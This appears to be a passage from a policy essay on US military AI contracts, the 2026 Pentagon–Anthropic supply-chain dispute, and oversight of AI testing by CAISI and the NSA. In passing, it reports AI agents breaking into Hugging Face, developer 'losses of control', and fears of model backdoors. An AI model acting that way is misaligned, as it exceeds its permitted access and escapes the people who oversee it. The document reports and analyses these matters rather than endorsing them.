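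Breaking Defense (2025) called the deal unusual because it put such a large sum into about one year, while many big technology contracts are spread over several years or even a decade. The extension to 2027 makes it look more ordinary. The government has obligated more money under OpenAI's smaller agreement with US Cyber Command. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists $3.5 million for "AI platform training" in October 2025, all of it obligated.

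The database lists the June award as competitive, with significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. If OpenAI completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon may therefore be able to move to production without holding another competition.

The Defense Department and OpenAI described the work differently. According to the contract notice, OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) described better health care for military families, easier access to purchasing data, and cyber defense, but did not mention warfighting. It also said that every use had to follow its usage policies. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a prototype program can include medical paperwork and combat planning, but they would lead readers to expect different risks.

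On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's was apparently the same award it had received in June. The office wanted the companies to develop workflows that use AI agents. According to Breaking Defense (2025), this was a step beyond the text-generating tools that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima had studied for almost 18 months.

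Industrial policy explains this history better than party politics does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta opened their models to defense users under President Biden, and the four large awards came under President Trump. The AI office described a "commercial-first approach" and praised American companies' talent. It would have had reason to support those companies even if it had seen no danger in AI.

### Changes at the companies

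Defense work has most clearly affected usage policies. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The version that took effect in November 2026 extended this requirement to law enforcement. It still bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, but OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of the policy's restrictions.

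In a separate statement of principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and targeting is "not categorically disallowed" but requires heightened scrutiny. In less than three years, OpenAI had replaced a public ban with judgments about each customer. It compares these decisions to a growing body of "case law", but it plans to share the precedents within the company and does not promise to publish them, so outsiders may not know what it has approved.

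Case-by-case decisions don't always loosen the rules. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists domestic surveillance among the uses still forbidden to government customers, while the company's 2024 announcement did not. Anthropic also considers whether an agency is subject to independent and democratic oversight, a condition few software sellers impose.

Defense work has also changed the products. In 2024 Anthropic offered agencies standard models under special terms. A year later it had built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for intelligence analysis, threat assessment and strategic planning that only people working in classified environments could use, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI's government program also offered custom national security models and "hands-on support".

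Supporting a model on a classified network requires people with clearances, so a developer has to hire them or work through a company that already employs them. Contract notices don't show how many of them the developers have hired. The best-documented link is Paul Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center while he was at the NSA and joined OpenAI's board after he left. Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) reported that he appeared with Sam Altman at Vanderbilt University in April 2025, where Altman said that OpenAI was proud to do national security work. Bigo saw similar movement between government and business among Europe's database specialists. But a board member does not write a company's tests, and nothing in the contract records connects Nakasone to OpenAI's award.

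Military customers also want different evaluations from those civilian institutes run. CAISI might test whether a model would help a stranger attack a power company, while a military buyer wants to know whether it helps an analyst finish a threat report before the commander needs it. An other transaction agreement gives the developer a financial reason to focus on what the buyer wants to know, because follow-on production depends on the prototype's success. Officials can include accuracy across languages or resistance to manipulation in their definition of success, but the public cannot see whether they did. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give civilian institutes access to their models after taking on defense work.

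The companies' financial stake in the security framing was still small in 2025. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024, so an initial $2 million from the Pentagon could hardly have affected OpenAI's finances. The chance of later production deals and the goodwill of officials were probably worth more to the companies. The AI office also expected the awards to help companies "understand and address critical national security needs", which is roughly how Bigo thinks newcomers to the field come to share its members' view.

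Some companies were already making the security argument themselves. Clegg wrote that American open models should succeed "over models from China and elsewhere". Fortune saw his post partly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. OpenAI warns in its principles that the balance of power could shift against democracies if they lack advanced AI while authoritarian states acquire it. That may well be true, but it also gives governments a reason to buy OpenAI's products.

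### The argument that the AI race weakens risk thresholds

Three months before the July awards, Khlaaf and Myers West, both of AI Now, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that developers and some AI safety organizations were using a supposed arms race with China to justify risks that the military would not normally accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr held that engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the ordinary risks of daily life. Because he did this work during an actual nuclear arms race, Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason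 why competition with China should excuse AI from similar limits.

Such a limit is called a *risk threshold*. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment often express it as a Safety Integrity Level, which sets how often a system may fail when someone needs it. A system at level 1, the lowest, may fail in 1% to 10% of cases, and one at level 4 in no more than 0.01%. Over 10,000 drone attacks, a defense system at level 1 could fail up to 1,000 times, and one at level 4 no more than once. No legislature or regulator has decided which level a language model must meet before it helps to defend a base.

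The authors argue that, without an agreed threshold, developers have turned to "safety revisionism", keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meaning. A *safety case*, for instance, is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The authors object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases to help set a target, when they should show that a system meets a target set by somebody else. They also reject general benchmarks as evidence of military fitness. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model can recognize a drone in bad weather, and aviation authorities likewise do not certify vehicles in general.

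Their main Pentagon example is Task Force Lima. They write that it evaluated models' general capabilities instead of using traditional defense methods, and that it led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" with few published details about testing. They contrast this with the Navy's chief information officer, who had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. They also worry that low military standards could spread to civilian systems such as policing and energy, because the military and civilian sectors borrow standards from each other.

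The paper is persuasive about the missing threshold. Its evidence that the race with China caused the omission is weaker, because it relies largely on statements by advocates of rapid adoption. Officials may also have lacked a suitable test for a technology that changes every few months. The paper also dismisses worries about autonomous AI as speculative, which is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Evaluations of general capabilities can reveal such dangers before anyone has chosen a specific military use.

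### What a military buyer can demand

Defenders of the contracts can reply that the Pentagon already has strict rules. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves recommend two of its established methods. The first, MIL-STD-882, is a standard for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing the rest. The second is the department's testing and evaluation system, which checks that a product meets its specification and works under realistic conditions. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether officials will insist on good testing when they are in a hurry than about what good testing is.

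The Defense Department can cite rules for AI that a commercial customer would rarely have. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that most available AI products were not "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles. OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified networks also refers to an existing directive that requires testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the clause. But that directive mainly concerns weapons, and it may not cover a model that only summarizes intelligence for the people who choose targets, one of the uses that most concern Khlaaf and Myers West.

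The Pentagon also had bargaining power, because it had four competing suppliers and had committed only 1% of the ceiling on OpenAI's contract at signing. It could have withheld further orders until a model passed its tests. The flexible contract form would let officials demand tests that no standard contract requires, but it would also let them ask for very little without many outsiders knowing. In GAO's sample of 18 weapon programs that used the form for prototypes, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted to see costs more clearly. The sample was too small and selective to represent the whole department.

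The xAI award suggests that the Pentagon did not use this power to keep out a supplier with a recent public failure. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. The Pentagon did not mention this when it announced the award. However, a prototype agreement does not in itself put a model into operation, and the Pentagon may have planned to test for such behavior later.

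Suppliers also have bargaining power and can use it to ask for stricter limits than the buyer wants. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

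## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the military's use of Claude broke down. Anthropic would not lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, under laws aimed mainly at saboteurs. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other.

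### A clause on lawful use

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the events she describes.

By January 2026 Anthropic's exceptions for the military went beyond intelligence analysis to offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but its policy had always banned the two uses. The bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans. The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement for two years. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and its AI office made the 2025 award with the bans in force.

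In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months.

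Amodei supported the ban on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully buy phone location records from a data broker. Its analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, but a model could combine them with other records to profile everyone in Ohio. The Pentagon's clause would permit this profiling if no law forbade it, but Anthropic's would not.

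Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But his answer did not address Amodei's concern about surveillance that is still legal. If the Pentagon would accept only the limits set by law, and the law did not yet prohibit that surveillance, any stricter limit had to go in the contract. A company executive and an under secretary therefore negotiated the limits of military AI by email.

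### The ultimatum and the phase-out

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile designating a company a supply chain risk with declaring it essential to national security.

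Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

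The department did the paperwork afterward. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders, which may have interrupted their joint work on nuclear risk.

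### What a supply-chain designation is

A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a supplier that might compromise the systems the government buys. Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the military open to attack through its purchases. A foreign intelligence service might, for example, pay a factory to hide a circuit in a router meant for a command post. The law defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or disrupt it.

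The 2010 law omits the usual procedures for barring a contractor, and Lin supposed that this was because most such adversaries are foreign and lack due process rights. The law instead requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

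The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, a law blog, called "rarely used". Companies challenge designations under it directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. It filed both on March 9.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
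| Early ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Request to suspend designation denied, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Central question | Whether officials punished speech and met the law's requirements | Whether the law requires a bad motive |

### Anthropic's other customers

Hegseth's post went much further than the 2010 law, which let the secretary keep Claude out of national security systems. A company that makes bolts for the Navy could still use Claude to write its payroll software under that law, because the software is unrelated to those systems. The post would require the company to give up either Claude or its Navy business.

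Customers reacted to the post before lawyers had worked out whether it was valid. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, which described them as fearful and confused. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The March injunction limited the immediate damage.

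### Two courts and two answers

When Lin blocked the measures on March 26, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In the same ruling, she used the word "Orwellian" for the idea that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

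In August the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism. She cited, among other evidence, Michael's memo, which said that the company's risk level rose as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. The risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that the company could have cleared up, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

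The misunderstanding concerned "backdoors". Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. This is technically possible because a developer decides how to train its models, but the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

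The D.C. Circuit found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change its model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because a company can be a risk under this law without any bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

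Henderson's objection seems right to me as a matter of degree, though not necessarily as a matter of law. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that builds a limit into its product could qualify.

 

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by early December. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

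### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Commanders also need to know before a battle that a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

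These are good reasons for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but much weaker reasons to cut the company off from civilian agencies and from contractors' unrelated business. The timing also supports Lin's view that the wider measures were a punishment. Officials had known about the restrictions for two years, but Hegseth did not threaten the designation until after newspapers had reported the dispute.

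The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim, so the question remains open. In April, the same judges had been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits include both uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

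The Pentagon may have found these limits easier to accept because they rely on rules it already had. For example, OpenAI's agreement for classified networks cites an existing directive on autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, but a limit based on Pentagon policy does offer less protection if the Pentagon can change the policy.

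Google and xAI presumably faced the same demand, since Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract. He told Anthropic that its competitors had not raised the same concerns.

### Government use by December 2026

The Pentagon kept using Claude for some time after calling it a risk. It relied on Anthropic's models during the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On November 20, Michael said the department did not use Claude for "war activities".

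Other parts of the government moved toward working with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, began using the model. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". On December 1 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a major defense contractor, had taken part in the pilot. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows this because it excludes Anthropic only from Defense Department work.

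### Loud speech and a procurement tool

The posts of February 27 come closer to a securitizing speech act than Kyle's speech in Munich or the text of Executive Order 14409. Trump said that Anthropic was putting American lives and national security in danger, and he claimed the right to act at once. The danger he and Hegseth named was the company's safety restrictions on its own product, not AI itself. They wanted the military to use more AI, with fewer conditions.

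The Paris School's account explains the start of the dispute poorly. The security professionals who vetted Anthropic had cleared it, the department had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2, and political appointees made the decision. Retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting the company, though former officials can speak more freely than serving ones. Party politics explains the tone better, since Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Industrial policy explains almost nothing, because the government was damaging one of the country's leading AI developers.

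The account better explains what happened next. In Balzacq's terms, the threat image built into the 2010 law is a saboteur. To use that law, officials had to describe a disagreement over contract terms as a danger of sabotage, which may be why Michael's memo referred to a "hostile party" and hidden backdoors. Information officers and contract staff then carried out the decision through removal deadlines and new contract clauses, as they would have for a compromised router.

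Some effects of the dispute will probably last whatever the full D.C. Circuit decides. Even Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and it has already moved its classified work to them. Hegseth's January instruction on "any lawful use" drew less attention than the posts, but it applies to every company that sells AI to the department, and neither of Anthropic's lawsuits challenged it.

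## Who can hold security agencies to account for AI

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because officials had attacked it by name and driven away customers. Most government work on AI risk leaves nobody with such an obvious grievance. If an agency tests a model badly, somebody outside the agency has to find out and be able to make it do better. The United States has several ways of doing this, but they work differently for a civilian science agency than for an intelligence agency.

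### Oversight of CAISI and the NSA compared

| Instrument | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | NSA, in the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Open hearings | The usual form, before science and commerce committees | Occasional |
| Public comment | NIST usually invites it on draft guidance | None on the classified benchmark |
| Inspectors general | The Commerce Department's | The NSA's own and the Defense Department's |
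| Intelligence committees | Little role | A legal right to information about intelligence activities |
| Courts | Records requests, but few binding decisions to challenge | Records requests, but a special law protects its activities |
| Budget | Public | Classified |

Voters can follow the debate over CAISI's budget, but they cannot find out what the NSA spends on testing models, because the government publishes only overall totals for the intelligence agencies. At an open House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, told Kratsios that it would eventually need closer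 to $100 million.

By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Committee members could ask to see the NSA's benchmark, the threshold and the list of designated models, none of which a university researcher can obtain. If the agency replied that testing a commercial product is cybersecurity work and not an intelligence activity, the armed services committees could ask instead.

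This arrangement is weak because the legislators cannot tell the public what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public learned of it in June, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The committee had known about the program for years, but Congress did not end the bulk collection until two years after the public learned of it.

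Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments and can read classified files. An NSA tester who thought the threshold was badly wrong could lawfully complain to one. However, the defense secretary can stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but must explain this to Congress. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's and some from civilian departments, which weakened this protection in defense and civilian departments alike.

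Courts help least when a decision is secret. A plaintiff usually has to show that the government has harmed it, and a bank may never find out that officials removed it from a list of trusted partners. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its organization and activities. CAISI is more open to records requests but hardly easier to sue, because it makes no binding decisions.

### Hickok's objections to Executive Order 14409

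The most detailed criticism of the order on these grounds is Merve Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports the order's aim of defending networks and accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order puts nothing in place of public scrutiny. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and provides no way to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. Researchers and small companies therefore cannot check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently.

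Hickok also objects that the order does not mention privacy or civil liberties, even though it gives the government early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people. She expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She would have preferred a public evaluation standard, and saw CAISI as the obvious place to build it because the center already had agreements with developers. Days after the order, news broke that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and she took this as evidence that the secrecy would spread.

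Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The Government Accountability Office keeps its general power to review federal programs even though the order does not mention it, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its auditors. Freedom-of-information law still applies, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit at least obtained a list of the records that officials were withholding. Hickok's criticism of the missing summary is stronger. The NSA could tell Congress how many models it had tested, how many it had designated and how long the reviews took without revealing any test questions, but the order does not require this, so legislators have to ask.

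### What Congress asked in 2026

On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to senior officials about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They wanted an explanation within 30 days, as "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This format is sensible because it requires officials to separate what is secret from what is merely unpublished. The senators warned that an unpredictable "black-box" process would drive customers to Chinese models, and relied less on democratic principle. They asked for a framework in law.

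Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He asked what justified the reported ousting of two CAISI directors, the removal of the center's announcement and the block on its reports, and he wanted answers by September 1. Much of the letter concerned propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate, but it had reportedly stopped publishing them.

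Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was incomplete. It cites the assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and Britain's institute published in July, the month after the reported instruction to stop. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. Readers learned about this security risk but not about the censorship. Perhaps officials made an exception for Chinese models, or for work with an ally that routinely publishes.

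Neither letter seems to have received a public answer by early December. The writers belonged to the minority party, and in practice only the majority can issue a subpoena. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had "failed to produce a single responsive document", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026). Her complaint suggests that a civilian department can ignore Congress about as easily as an intelligence agency can. It is not evidence of special secrecy about AI, because she was writing about the committee's outstanding requests in general.

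Members of Congress faced the same obstacle with other questions. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked in October how far industry had influenced the unpublished testing framework. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported that Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of chatbots by the president and the military. They did so even though they argued that Americans had "a right to know" whether faulty AI advice had contributed to a strike on an Iranian school. Legislators may accept a private answer because they don't think they can get a public one.

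Members of both parties were concerned about AI itself. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had also written about the halted reports. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI legislation at once, arguing that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents by companies. The House then left a day early for a recess that lasted until after the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

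While they waited for the agencies, legislators turned to the companies. On September 15, Science Committee members from both parties met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and METR to discuss recent losses of control. On October 28, Democratic committee leaders asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies could refuse, but if they agreed, Congress would no longer depend on the executive branch to learn about these incidents.

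Democrats won both chambers on November 3, so from January they will be able to subpoena the Commerce Department's papers on CAISI. Lofgren said she would seek to chair the Science Committee, and on November 12 she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records. That committee does not oversee the NSA, which has its own benchmark. When testing moves from CAISI to the NSA, oversight moves from a committee that usually meets in public to committees that often meet in private.

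### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton had already called AI a "national security issue" in a television interview, though he rejected a pause in its development. His three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering. Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, had negotiated with Anthropic.

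The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. Its findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Press accounts of the Force's charter mention no duty to report to Congress or the public. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plan before the announcement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that Congress had not authorized the initiative.

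Clayton's appointment is weaker evidence of a takeover by security professionals than his title suggests. He was a Wall Street lawyer and a financial regulator before the Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief in July, and he has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has cited financial regulators' risk management as a model for AI. Under the charter, the Force must also consider whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, a requirement that a consumer regulator might equally propose.

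Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael on the Force frames model safety as a national security matter to be handled with "executive discretion and secrecy". He said this framing comes at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The Force includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. This counts somewhat against him, but the intelligence director chairs the Force. The Justice Department then launched its own task force on November 5 to work with Clayton. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

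The Commerce Department had been losing its role since the summer. Trump addressed his June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to 15 officials, including the treasury secretary and the head of the personnel office, but not the commerce secretary. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises clear lines of accountability for AI systems in use. That probably means accountability up the chain of command, so that a commander knows who answers for a system's mistake, but it does not give anyone outside the government a way to ask who is responsible.

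### The informal reporting line

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two unnamed former officials and does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of a changed result.

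Informal influence over the center would be harder to trace than a formal move. If the president formally moved the center, there would be a written order and a budget transfer, and Congress could object. If a White House aide instead phoned the center and suggested leaving a model's worst score out of a summary, the center would still belong to the Commerce Department on paper, and there might be no record of the call. Freedom-of-information law would cover the center's own files, but not those of White House offices whose only job is to advise the president.

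The arrangement also only partly fits the Paris School's account. It takes testing out of a science agency's normal chain of command, but it brings the testers closer to political staff, who may have no more experience of intelligence work than the scientists. No later announcement seems to have formalized or ended the arrangement.

### The argument for closeness to power

Some people think the center would gain from the move, because officials close to the president might give it more prominence and money, and it is short of both. The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer, which also counted part of a government loan, put the center's funding at about $15 million this year and the British figure at almost six times that. Despite the different ratios, both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

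The center's lack of authority is a bigger problem than money, because no company or other federal office has to act on its findings. A public report that everyone ignores may protect fewer people than a secret briefing that persuades an official to delay a dangerous release. The Commerce Department, which houses the center, also isn't neutral, because its main mission is economic growth. For this reason, some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State department, according to Transformer.

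Overseers can also get better evidence when a test is classified. An intelligence committee's staff could, in principle, examine the actual tasks, whereas readers of a published report would see only a description. Review by a few informed overseers is better than no review when a test's details have to stay secret.

These are good arguments for giving the center more power, but they do not show that an informal link to the White House would provide it. Such influence lasts only as long as White House officials want to listen. The NSA's part in the testing framework does not solve the problem either, because developers can decline to take part. So far the most concrete funding proposal has come from the open committee process. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) lists ten AI bills that the Science Committee took up on June 25. The committee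 unanimously approved one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and double its annual funding to $20 million.

### Britain's divided oversight

The British institute's example suggests that an agency can have influence without relying on secrecy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute shares its findings with regulators and GCHQ's cyber center, and it publishes much of its work. Because it is part of a civilian department, a minister answers for it in the House of Commons, the Commons science committee can question its leaders in public, and freedom-of-information law applies to its records.

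GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and can have sensitive material removed from the committee's reports. A senior judge reviews the agency's use of surveillance powers, and a special tribunal hears complaints, but neither is responsible for checking whether a test of an AI model was sound.

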